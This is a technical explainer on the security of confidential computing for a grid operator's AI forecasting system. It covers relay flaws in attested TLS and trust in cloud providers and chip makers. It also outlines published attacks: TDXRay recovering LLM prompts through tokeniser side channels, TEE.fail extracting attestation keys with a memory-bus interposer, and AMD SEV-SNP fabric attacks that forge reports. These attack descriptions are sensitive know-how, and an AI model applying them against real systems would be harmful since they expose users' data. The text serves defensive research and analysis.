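NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI. According to the entry, an attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key from the TEE, for instance through physical access or a side channel. Cocos AI's developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, accept the finding in *TLS and TEEs*. They call extracting a key from a well-configured TEE "non-trivial", but acknowledge that their protocol has no other defence if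 it happens.

Meta's design had a different weakness. Trail of Bits, a security company that audited the design, writes in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that the attestation report originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the client. An attacker who compromised one TEE once could have saved its report and TLS keys and replayed them indefinitely. The audit did not find the relay attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet describe a version of Meta's system that used only the client's TLS random number, the weakest design in the table.

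*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, September 2026) still lists Meta's updated specification as vulnerable, although the update adds the server's public key. That assessment may not describe the current system, because Meta's white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), has a third version dated 20 October 2026.

The September document is an individual submission to the IETF, not the organisation's position. It lists 14 published security notices, but these cover fewer than 14 separate flaws, because three record the original Cocos AI problem in different databases. Seven concern products of one company, Privasys. The most severe notice concerns Contrast policies that fail to detect some replaced software images, and another concerns Cocos AI accepting evidence with an empty report data field. Both are serious, but they are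 errors in particular products and provide little evidence about the timing problem in the handshake.

Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because the Cocos AI flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, while several attacks on the hardware scored between 2.5 and 5.9. Their comparison also includes two attacks on the memory wires that have no score. Intel does not plan to issue a vulnerability entry for such attacks because it never promised to stop them. The scores therefore partly reflect what each vendor promised, so they are a poor measure of which attack would hurt the grid operator most.

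Vendors have responded to the findings. In July 2026 the consortium archived its sample program, and the draft standard's developers withdrew the draft. In September Privasys switched to performing attestation after the handshake.

### Did the hardware fail?

Van Lare (2026), who works for the confidential computing software vendor Anjuna, replies in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol and left the hardware and remote attestation intact. He recommends attesting the machine first, releasing a secret only to machines that pass, and then building the connection from that secret. A machine that only forwards another machine's evidence would never receive the secret.

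Van Lare is right that nobody had to break a chip to find the flaw, and NIST's key-release example already follows a similar order. But his approach does not by itself make diversion impossible, although he claims it does. The warehouse server in the earlier example runs the approved program in a genuine TEE, so it would pass attestation and receive the secret. Its owner could then try to extract the secret from memory. To rule this out, the operator needs to know which machine it is dealing with, or at least who owns it.

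Attestation after the handshake deals with relaying more directly, because the key that encrypts the data exists by then and the evidence can refer to it. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, knew of no attacks on this approach in April 2026, though he and his colleagues were still checking their own proposal for it. Miladinovic and colleagues warn that the client could send its first data before the check is complete.

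*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. A gate on the client's side holds back the client's last handshake message and all data while attestation runs in parallel. The gate releases them if attestation succeeds and discards them otherwise. The TLS messages stay the same, so the operator could add the gate without replacing the server's TLS software. None of these designs helps if an attacker can read the session key out of the TEE.

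### Where the machine stands

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, point out that an attestation report contains no evidence of where the processor is installed. Customers therefore cannot tell from the report whether the processor is in a guarded data centre or an attacker's warehouse. This matters because they rely on the data centre's security to prevent the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their guarantees.

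Processors have unique numbers that can appear in the evidence. The grid operator could keep a list of its servers' numbers and reject all others. But participants in the IETF discussions have asked how a customer would obtain genuine numbers. A cloud provider that moves virtual machines between servers would also have to keep the list up to date. On Amazon's shared AMD servers, the signature identifies the provider instead of the chip, so it shows whose server it is but not where it is.

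Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which uses the TPM in the server to add a second root of trust alongside the chip maker's.

1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers, so a signature from that TPM shows that the server belongs to the provider.
2. When the server starts, its firmware and hypervisor are hashed into the TPM. A signing key becomes usable only if those hashes are correct.
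3. The confidential virtual machine's own start-up leaves two records, one in the TDX registers and one in a virtual TPM that uses the signing key.
4. Software in the virtual machine links the two signed records, and the verifier checks that they agree.

An attacker might try to combine a TDX report from the warehouse with a TPM record from the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues prove in a mathematical model that their design prevents this, even if the attacker controls the host's software. They built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP has no registers for recording events after launch, so the method does not yet work on it.

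The design requires users to trust the cloud provider again, at least for physical security. Rezabek and colleagues justify this by arguing that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That is a fair assumption about a large company's policy, but a much weaker one about a single technician, who works inside the certified building and doesn't bear the company's losses. The TPM also cannot detect whether someone has removed the server from the building, so the provider would have to revoke the certificates of missing machines.

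A utility that rents servers directly knows from its contract where they should be. One that buys a forecasting service from a software company that rents the servers has less information about their location, and would gain more from evidence of it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) has a similar aim. It proves which organisation a machine belongs to and presents this as a defence against both diversion and relay attacks, assuming that physical attacks are infeasible at a trustworthy organisation.

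Customers cannot simply enable either proposal. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a working group that included people at Google formed after a November 2024 talk to press for improvements to Intel's attestation, but the effort petered out when several members moved on to other work.

### The cloud provider's share of the software

In principle, a confidential virtual machine removes the cloud provider from the trusted computing base. Eisoldt and colleagues tested this claim in 2025 on five products from the three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They examined which parts of the software a customer could verify without trusting the provider. No product let a customer verify all of the software. The table shows the four products that offer whole virtual machines.

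| Product | Virtual firmware | Operating system | Access to the attestation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, SEV-SNP | Closed source | Measured by Microsoft's closed-source virtual TPM | Only a copy saved at start-up |
| Amazon, SEV-SNP | Open source, so customers can recalculate its hash | Not measured, and Amazon's closed-source tool alters the image before launch | Directly from the hardware |
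| Google Cloud, SEV-SNP | Closed source | Measured only by Google's own virtual TPM | Directly from the hardware |
| Google Cloud, TDX | Closed source | Measured in TDX registers by Google's firmware | Directly from the hardware |

With closed-source firmware, a customer can compare the measured hash only with a value that the provider publishes. A match shows that the machine runs the provider's official firmware, but the customer cannot tell what that firmware does. On Google's TDX machines, this also weakens the later measurements, because the same firmware records the hashes of the operating system.

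On Azure, a layer of Microsoft software stood between the virtual machine and the hardware. It requested the attestation report once, at start-up, and saved it, so the customer could not include a new nonce and had no proof that the report was recent. Microsoft was developing an open-source version of this layer, called OpenHCL. Rezabek and colleagues later described the closed version as the one used before OpenHCL, so this part of the finding may be out of date.

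Microsoft also offers a service, Microsoft Azure Attestation, that checks the evidence. The service runs in an SGX enclave and supplies evidence about its own software. But its code is closed, so customers can again compare the software's hash only with Microsoft's own figure. They can choose another verifier instead.

These products protect the customer against one dishonest employee at the provider, but offer little protection against a decision by the company. If a rogue administrator swaps Google's firmware for an altered version, the hash no longer matches Google's published value, and the operator's key broker withholds the key. To get past that check, the attacker would need to corrupt the official release or the published value, which would normally take several people in different teams. Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that the products are, strictly speaking, superfluous because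 the customer has to trust the provider anyway, but that goes too far because it treats the provider as a single person.

ANSSI similarly tells customers who consider their provider potentially hostile not to rely on confidential virtual machines. It also warns that the provider often regains access through other services. If the operator's virtual machine uses the provider's database, login system or key management, those services handle its data outside the TEE. Services that a provider markets as "confidential" have the same problem, because the provider controls them and the customer cannot meaningfully attest them. Bringing one's own encryption key does not help if the provider's system then uses it.

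Providers could easily fix some of this. ANSSI asks them to publish the source code of their virtual firmware and let customers replace it, or at least reproduce its hash. Amazon's open firmware shows that a large provider can publish the code. Eisoldt and colleagues suspect that other providers have limited incentive to make such changes. Many customers use confidential computing to hide data from business partners, for instance when several banks search for money laundering together, and they regard the cloud provider as neutral. A grid operator that wants protection from the provider is a less typical customer. German health care has stricter needs. Gematik, which sets the specifications for electronic patient records, requires that the infrastructure provider be technically unable to reach the keys.

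If the operator ran its own verifier, it would not have to trust the provider to judge the evidence, but it would still depend on the provider for firmware. The operator would also need reference values to compare the evidence against. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* notes that collections of such values, covering every combination of firmware, bootloader, kernel and settings, largely do not exist for TPM evidence. It cites a survey by the market researcher IDC in which 84% of IT leaders named validating attestation as their main obstacle to adoption. A utility with a few identical servers has an easier task than a company with thousands of different ones. But ANSSI points out that when the keys are kept on separate premises, a fault at either site, or in the link between them, can stop the whole system.

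### The chip maker

Anyone who uses a TEE must trust the company that made it. AMD keeps the private root key behind all its attestation certificates, and Intel and NVIDIA hold equivalent keys. Someone with such a key could certify a processor that does not exist, and verifiers that trust the root would accept its reports. The chip makers also write and sign the firmware that enforces isolation. If a maker signed a version that copied customers' memory keys, the attestation report would show a valid signature and a recent version number.

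Independent checks are limited. Outside researchers have reviewed parts of the code, including Intel's TDX module, but ANSSI notes that none of these platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying security products. As of October 2025, the scheme did not have a set of requirements for this kind of remote execution. Buyers therefore rely on the manufacturer's documents and on the researchers who look for flaws.

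Manufacturers can also weaken the system by accident. On some AMD Zen 5 processors, a flawed instruction for supplying random numbers could return values that were not random enough while reporting success. A program that used those values to create its TLS key might have produced one that an attacker could guess without breaking into the TEE. The attestation report would have looked normal, because the hardware signs the public key without checking how the program generated it. Sardar and colleagues cite the flaw as an example of how this could happen, and do not claim that it compromised any attested TLS system.

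Servers contain other small processors with their own firmware, and the user must trust any that the TEE depends on. AMD's security processor, which signs the attestation reports, is part of the trusted computing base. Intel's platforms include the Management Engine, a controller that runs Intel's closed firmware independently of the operating system. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, which lets staff restart a machine or replace its firmware remotely. TEE designs treat this controller as part of the untrusted host. It should not be able to read a confidential virtual machine's memory, but it can switch the server off.

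A long-running dispute over Intel's SGX keys shows how a manufacturer can lose a secret. In 2024 the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted two root keys from an Intel chip, but only in encrypted form. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* explains that the keys were useless without the Global Wrapping Key, a 128-bit key built into the processor's circuitry. Intel (2024) agreed and said the underlying flaws affected four older chip families, only two of which supported SGX. TDX was not affected.

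On 31 March 2026 a researcher from Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, announced that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key itself from a Gemini Lake chip, one of the two families with SGX. In a notice headed "Potential Intel SGX Key Disclosure", Intel (2026) said on 8 April that the work appeared to extend the earlier research, on machines that he had physical access to, that lacked current updates and whose makers had not enabled a recommended write protection. If his claim is correct, the encryption that made the 2024 extraction harmless no longer protects those keys.

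Gemini Lake is a family of low-power chips for inexpensive computers. The grid operator's rented servers would not use it, so the practical risk to the operator is small. But the case shows why secrets built into silicon are risky. The manufacturer cannot replace them with an update, so the only remedy is for verifiers to stop accepting the affected chips.

### Legal orders and European sovereignty

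A government may be able to use the law to obtain data that an attacker would have to steal. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can order a provider to disclose data on its servers in any country. If a confidential virtual machine works as intended, the provider can hand over only encrypted memory. The protection is weaker if an order can also make the provider change the firmware it supplies. Amazon's customers could notice that the new firmware's hash did not match the published source code, but Google's customers would see a new hash and have only Google's assurance that it was correct.

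An order to a chip maker to sign altered firmware would reach even further, and ANSSI lists such pressure among the threats that confidential computing does not address. This is one reason for the European objection to relying on it. Sardar (2026) argues in *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* that European users have to trust non-European chip manufacturers and their supply chains. He adds that American users have a sovereignty problem too, since an attacker can relay their connections anywhere in the world.

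Public authorities share some of these doubts. Carina Hilt, a spokesperson for BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, told The Register that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements of digital sovereignty, because customers still depend on outside services such as identity and key management. Sardar and colleagues quote Hilt in support of their findings on attested TLS, but the quote concerns sovereignty and does not mention relay attacks. ANSSI has ruled that the technology does not by itself satisfy section 19.6, on protection from non-European law, of SecNumCloud, the French standard for trusted cloud services.

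The objection is a strong argument against presenting confidential computing as a substitute for a trusted provider, but a much weaker one for leaving the protection switched off. An ordinary server contains the same American processor, which a malicious manufacturer could also compromise. Without a TEE, the operator has to trust both the manufacturer and every administrator with access to the host.

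Using several manufacturers reduces the dependence for some purposes. The grid operator could run its forecast on an Intel server and an AMD server and compare the results. If one predicted a peak of 9,900 MW and the other 9,800 MW from the same data, staff would know something was wrong, but not which server to believe. An attacker would have to compromise both to change the forecast unnoticed. However, a second server weakens secrecy, because each server decrypts its own copy of the weights and a flaw in either one exposes them. A second manufacturer also does not settle the European objection when Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Arm's designs come from Britain and other companies build the chips, but in 2025 Rezabek and colleagues knew of no generally available hardware with Arm's confidential computing.

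Anyone can search an openly published chip design for errors or hidden functions. Caliptra, a project started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, publishes the design of a root of trust for data-centre chips, and OpenTitan does the same for a separate security chip. A buyer still cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches the published design, and must also trust whoever issues the chip's certificates. The processor outside the root of trust, including the parts that keep virtual machines apart, remains proprietary.

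ANSSI recommends that an operator that fears its provider or a foreign government use a provider it can trust, or dedicated servers in a building with controlled access. On its own servers, the operator can choose the virtual firmware, measure the whole start-up sequence and decide who enters the room. It would still use a foreign company's processor, but that company would have no staff in the building, and a government could no longer get to the machine through an order to a cloud provider.

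## Espionage: what an attacker can still read

Even if the grid operator can trust its suppliers as companies, one of their administrators or technicians may try to read its data. The guarantee against such a person is only that the host should not learn the plaintext (the unencrypted contents) of protected memory. In slides on SEV-SNP, AMD's Brijesh Singh says the aim is to prevent the hypervisor from reading the data of the customer's virtual machine. The only physical attacks Singh lists as covered are "offline" ones, such as removing the memory chips and reading what is left in them.

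AMD's guarantee does not cover side channels, such as the pattern of a program's memory accesses. Wilke's (2025) dissertation on how well TEEs work, however, introduces them as locking out even the infrastructure's operator, with memory encryption preventing physical attacks. A customer who relied on that description would expect more protection than AMD promises.

### Prompts recovered without reading memory

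*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) describes how a malicious host can recover prompts from a confidential virtual machine under Intel TDX. The attacker controls the hypervisor but has no physical access and no help from software inside the virtual machine.

The leak comes from the tokeniser, the program that splits a prompt into tokens and looks up each token's number for the language model. The tokeniser keeps its vocabulary in many short lists. It hashes a token to choose a list, then goes through that list until it finds the token. In one example from the paper, a search for "Hello" reads the entry for "PAINT", then the one for "Hello", and stops. A host that knows where each entry is stored and sees where the search stops learns the word without decrypting anything.

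The host gets this information in two steps. TDX lets the hypervisor temporarily block pages of private memory, partly to move virtual machines between servers. When the tokeniser accesses a blocked page, it stops, revealing to the hypervisor which page it was. The host then checks which 64-byte lines of that page are in the processor's cache. It cannot read the lines, but an attempt takes about 350 clock cycles if the virtual machine has not used the line and, on one tested processor, over 150 more if it has. By default, TDXRay uses a more reliable method, based on a processor feature that aborts an operation when it conflicts with a cached line.

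First, the host has to find where the vocabulary is stored in memory, which it does by sending its own prompts and watching which pages the tokeniser uses. For Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, this took about 4,000 prompts and six hours, though Hornetz and colleagues expect that combining tokens could cut this to about 120 prompts. The locations stay the same until the program restarts. This step is easy against a public chatbot, but the grid operator's system accepts questions only from the control room, so the attacker would need a staff login or some other way to feed it chosen text.

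The researchers ran the attack on an Intel Xeon 6736P, against a virtual machine with one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory. They recovered 500 short questions, each from a single use, and had another language model pick the prompt out of the noisy result. They scored each attempt as

similarity = 1 − d / L

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the recovered text into the real prompt, and L is the length of the longer text. Two wrong characters in a 40-character question give 95%. In a second test, they tried to recover personal details from 500 invented customer profiles.

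| | Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles with full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with social security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

These figures assume that the host has already located the vocabulary, a step that worked almost perfectly in a separate test with Llama 3.2. The underlying signals also appeared on two other Xeon processors, the Silver 4510 and the Gold 6526Y. While being observed, the tokeniser took an average of 62 milliseconds per question with Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds with Gemma 3, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

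A protected GPU does not stop this attack, because tokenisation normally runs on the CPU. Encrypting the weights does not stop it either, because the attacker needs only the vocabulary, which most private models keep from the public model they started from. For the grid operator, the leak would expose the control room's questions and any outage notices or maintenance reports that the software adds to them. Hornetz and colleagues expect that a similar attack could recover the model's answers, but they did not test this. The attack does not reveal the weights, and it does not work on the numerical load forecast, which does not use a tokeniser.

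### Who has to close the leak

Intel replied in a security notice, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the TEE can prevent this kind of attack if its developers follow Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD replied in a May 2026 notice of the same name that such techniques are already known and lie outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. It advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. The researchers tested only Intel processors, and they explain on their project page that the four signals they found rely on Intel features. However, other researchers have carried out cache attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines.

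Intel is right that software can stop this attack. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the tokeniser's table with a data-oblivious map, whose memory access patterns are indistinguishable whatever the program looks up. Lookups took 52 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds per token, far less than the model takes to answer a short question. *OTRO* (2026) describes another tokeniser built on the same principle.

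The grid operator probably did not write its tokeniser and may not know whether it leaks. Attestation does not help, because it only shows that the approved tokeniser is running. Any other program whose memory accesses depend on secret data also needs its own fix. The operator could run software in the virtual machine that watches for an unusual number of page faults, the interruptions that TDXRay causes. Intel could do more by letting customers switch off page blocking for virtual machines that never move between servers. It could also change how the cache handles conflicting requests, but that would require new processors.

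Other software attacks have broken the guarantee itself. The Fabricked attack gave a malicious host access to the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has since released firmware updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to use only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Once an attacker has that secret, firmware updates offer little protection, because it also yields the signing keys for newer versions. A verifier that requires the latest firmware could therefore still accept a forged report.

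### How a tapped wire revealed a signing key

An attacker with physical access can install an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. A passive interposer only records the signals. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues used one to follow an enclave's memory accesses, because the addresses on the wires are not encrypted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for the equipment such an attack needs. In 2025, Chuang and Seto's group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks that cost far less.

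| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Affected processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Intel Xeon 6, AMD EPYC with Zen 5 |
| Technologies | SGX | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and the Intel models from Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025). The TEE.fail researchers built the interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. They recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument for debugging circuits.

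The attacker also has to control the server's operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, and the equipment can observe only one of the two channels on a single module. The researchers changed the operating system so that the data they wanted went through that channel, and forced the processor to fetch it from memory instead of the cache.

Both attacks work because the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. To sign a message, the processor's software picks a new secret number, k, and works through it a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose from a small set of prepared values. The researchers built a dictionary that linked ciphertexts to those values, which let them read k piece by piece. In the toy cipher from the section on isolation, a 2 at address A always became a 5 and a 3 became an 8. Someone who saw 5, 8, 5 there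 would know that k was 232.

With k, the attacker can calculate the private key from a single signature. The signature scheme, ECDSA, uses the formula

s = (h + r × d) / k

where d is the private key, h is the message's hash, and r and s make up the signature. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. In a toy version with the prime 11, let h = 4, r = 3, d = 5 and k = 2. Then h + r × d is 19, which leaves 8, and dividing by 2 gives s = 4. An attacker who knows everything except d computes s × k − h = 4 and looks for a number that leaves 4 when multiplied by 3. The answer is 5, because 15 − 11 = 4. Without k, finding d is infeasible at realistic sizes.

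On Intel processors, the researchers used this method to extract the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the key that signs a machine's quotes. They could then certify their own signing key and forge SGX or TDX quotes on any computer. The processor was fully updated, and Intel's checks still rated it "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. One forged quote passed the signature check even though its measurements were nonsensical.

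The keys stolen on AMD's Zen 5 processors belonged to a program inside the virtual machine. AMD had given these chips a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the wires.

The thefts also undermine GPU attestation, although nobody extracted a key from NVIDIA. Composite attestation relies on the processor's signature to link a GPU to a virtual machine, and the researchers could forge that signature. Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of another computer's GPU as their own and passed NVIDIA's check while running programs without any TEE.

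### Why one key endangers other machines

Suppose an attacker buys a used Xeon server, extracts its attestation key at home and reroutes the grid operator's connection, as in the diversion attack described earlier. That attack required a genuine TEE running the approved program, but an attacker with the stolen key needs neither. Without touching the operator's rented server, they forge a quote that contains the operator's expected measurements and the attacker's public key. The key broker then uses that public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights, and the control room sends its questions and grid data to the attacker.

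A list of approved servers would prevent this, because a forged quote still carries the certificate of the processor whose key was stolen. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and Intel says platform owners can show which certificates belong to them. Intel has also published a specification for Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a server's owner signs a statement that they control a particular processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the tools for it had not yet shipped.

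A list of approved machines does not help if several of them share a secret and one is compromised. Every server in Secret, a blockchain network valued at $57 million, kept the same master key in an enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted one server's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. If a software company sold one forecasting model to twenty utilities and encrypted every copy with the same key, it could lose the weights through the least secure server. Using a different key for each copy would not protect the weights if the copies were identical, but it would keep each utility's own data separate.

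### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD had already declared such attacks out of scope, and neither changed its position after TEE.fail. According to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it did not plan any mitigations. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies made the same argument about the DDRop attack in September 2026.

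The problem is also hard to fix. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the encryption engine through a processor update. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware, partly because Intel discontinued the consumer version of SGX, which resisted this kind of attack by encrypting each write differently.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) agrees with the vendors that the attacks require physical access, but rejects this as a defence because it is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Customers use enclaves to keep their data from the server's operator, who has physical access. Chuang and colleagues similarly point out that some applications promise users they need not trust the operator, while the chip makers rely on the operator to guard the building.

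Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, replied that the main benefits are protection from malicious software on the same machine and proof of what is running. Stopping every physical attack would require tamper-resistant casing like that of a hardware security module (HSM). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that large cloud providers have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. Someone would have to bring the equipment in, attach it to a working server and retrieve the data without a colleague noticing. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that earlier DDR5 interposers were also easier to detect because they had to slow the memory down to work with second-hand equipment.

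As the vendors say, they never promised to stop these attacks, but that does not help a customer who bought the technology to exclude the provider. The grid operator's risk depends largely on who the attacker is. A rogue technician would also need control of the host's software, which in a large company is usually another person's job. The provider controls both the software and who enters the building, so the technology cannot exclude a provider determined to read the data.

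Guards at the data centre also do not protect against the use of keys stolen from servers elsewhere, so the operator still has to check which server it has reached.

### What leaves the TEE by design

An AI model running in a TEE still has to send out its answers, which can reveal a lot. An intruder with a control-room employee's password could ask which lines are close to their limits. The system would accept the question as legitimate, and every attestation check would succeed.

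Repeated questions can also reveal how the model works. Suppose the load forecast depended only on temperature and followed the formula

load = a + b × temperature

If a user asked for forecasts at 0 °C and −1 °C and got 9,900 MW and 10,000 MW, they could work out that a is 9,900 and b is −100 in the formula a + b × temperature. They could then predict 10,400 MW at −5 °C without the operator's system. A real forecasting model has many more inputs and is not a straight line, so the attacker would collect many inputs and answers and train an imitation on them. This is called model extraction. The copy would be only approximate, but the attacker might still be able to use it to search privately for inputs that mislead the original.

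The operator can make this harder by limiting how often each user can ask for a forecast and which inputs they can change. A limit of one forecast every five minutes gives an attacker at most 288 examples a day. This would inconvenience staff who need to test many scenarios, so the operator might exempt their accounts.

Encrypted network traffic still shows the length and timing of messages. If the language model sends its answer one token at a time, the size of each encrypted message can indicate the token's length. Hornetz and colleagues cite Carlini and Nasr, who found that someone watching only the network could learn limited information from response times, such as the topic of a conversation. An observer who saw forty questions at 3 a.m. instead of the usual two could guess that the grid was in trouble, even without knowing the topic. The software can pad messages to a fixed length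 and send them at regular intervals, but this adds traffic and slows answers.

Logs are easier to overlook. Developers often record prompts and errors to find out why a program failed. If the grid operator's software sends these records to the cloud provider's monitoring service, the provider can read them even if the TEE protects the original prompt. A copy of the program's memory saved after a crash could contain the weights as well. The operator should encrypt such records inside the virtual machine or keep sensitive data out of them.

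Finally, the relying party has access to the secrets it releases. At the grid operator, those with access include the people who manage the key broker and anyone with an unencrypted copy of the weights. An engineer who can edit the broker's policy could approve a program that sends every prompt to an outside address. The TEE would run that program and keep the provider from seeing what it did. Requiring two people to approve each policy change and storing the original weights offline would both help.

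### What each attacker could read

The table assumes that the operator uses a confidential virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode, with up-to-date firmware and debugging switched off.

| Attacker's position | Grid data | Prompts | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant on the same server | Protected, apart from possible side channels | Protected, apart from possible side channels | Protected, apart from possible side channels |
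| Administrator who controls the host's software | Text that the language model reads is exposed on Intel; other data depends on how programs access memory | Largely readable on Intel, unless the tokeniser hides its memory accesses | Not exposed by TDXRay |
| Someone with host control and physical access | At risk through stolen keys | At risk through stolen keys | At risk, because stolen keys can unlock the encrypted weights |
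| Someone with an attestation key stolen from another machine | Exposed if they can reroute the connection and the operator does not check which machine it has reached | Exposed under the same conditions | Exposed under the same conditions, because the key broker releases the key |
| Chip manufacturer, or someone with its root keys | Potentially exposed | Potentially exposed | Potentially exposed |
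| Intruder with a staff password | Whatever the system will reveal in its answers | Any earlier prompts that the account can open | An approximate copy, through many queries |
| Insider who controls the operator's keys or policy | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

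## Tampering: when protected code or data can be changed

An attacker who can read the control room's prompts must still defeat a second guarantee to change a forecast. Under that guarantee, the host should not be able to alter protected code or data unnoticed, or pass off other software as the approved program.

TEEs protect against tampering differently before and after launch. If an administrator edits the forecasting program before the virtual machine starts, the measurement changes and the key broker withholds the key. Once the machine is running, nothing measures the program again, and only isolation stops the host from writing to its memory.

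The measurement also depends on isolation, because the server must store it until the customer asks for a report. On an AMD server, the security processor keeps each virtual machine's measurement and debug setting on an encrypted page in ordinary memory. The Reverse Map Table, which records each page's owner, prevents the hypervisor from overwriting that page. An attacker who controls the table can therefore change a running program and forge the evidence of which program started.

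### Misdirecting AMD's security processor

In 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks that break SEV-SNP with software alone. All four tamper with the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries data between the cores, memory, security processor and other devices. The hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that prepares a server before its operating system loads, both help configure this network. The researchers explain on their website, XCA, that this was reasonable when customers trusted both. SEV-SNP treats both as possible attackers, but it still let them change the network that the security processor depends on.

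As a simplified example, suppose the Reverse Map Table occupies addresses 100 to 199, and a routing rule sends addresses 0 to 999 to memory. A malicious BIOS lets the attacker add a second rule that sends addresses 100 to 199 to a device. If an ordinary core writes to address 150, the data still goes to memory, but if the security processor writes there, the network checks the device rules first and sends the data to the device. If no device answers at that address, the data is lost without an error.

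*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) used this behaviour while the server was setting up SEV-SNP. The security processor's writes to initialise the Reverse Map Table never reached memory, so the table kept whatever the hypervisor had put there beforehand. That included the entries that protect the table itself, so the hypervisor could edit it from then on.

AMD provides a lock for the routing rules, and the BIOS should trigger it before the operating system starts. The researchers' modified BIOS skipped that step, and the security processor did not check whether the rules were locked. The lock alone would not have been enough, because a malicious BIOS could add the false rule before triggering it. Schlüter and colleagues therefore recommend that the security processor confirm the lock and then recalculate which addresses belong to memory and which to devices.

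With the table under their control, they switched on debugging in a virtual machine that had started with it off. The setting is encrypted, so they could not simply write the value they wanted. But when they altered the encrypted block, it decrypted to random-looking data, in which the debug bit had an even chance of being on. The expected number of attempts is

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2

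In 1,006 runs, turning on debugging took 1.97 attempts on average and 21 at most, with a mean time of 1.59 milliseconds. With debugging on, the hypervisor can ask the security processor to decrypt the virtual machine's memory or write new contents to it. On the grid operator's server, the hypervisor could replace a forecast of 9,900 MW with 9,800 MW. The operator would have checked the attestation report at start-up, when debugging was still off. A later report might show the changed setting, unless the attacker had restored the original block by then.

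In the second experiment, Schlüter and colleagues forged the attestation report. They started a harmless virtual machine and saved its measurement. They then started an altered one and overwrote its measurement with the saved value. In every attempt, the security processor signed a report that described the harmless software. An attacker could use this method to start an altered forecasting program and still receive the key to the weights.

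### Three more ways to deceive it

The second attack, BreakFAST, does not need a modified BIOS. A hypervisor is allowed to ask the security processor to move or copy virtual machines' pages. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde made the controls of an on-chip component appear at the same addresses as such pages. The security processor has the highest privileges on the chip, so when it carried out the request, it wrote the attacker's values into controls that the hypervisor could not change directly. The researchers used this to switch off the check that keeps devices such as network cards out of protected memory. Each attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and needed no knowledge of the victim's software.

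The Staleus attack, published in August 2026, exploits out-of-date data in memory and doesn't reroute anything. The security processor normally checks the cores' caches for data newer than the copy in memory, but the hypervisor could turn this check off. The security processor then worked from out-of-date memory, and a core's cache could later overwrite what the security processor had written. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that when the security processor copies a page, it can lose the virtual machine's latest changes. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports that the researchers also used the flaw to switch on debugging.

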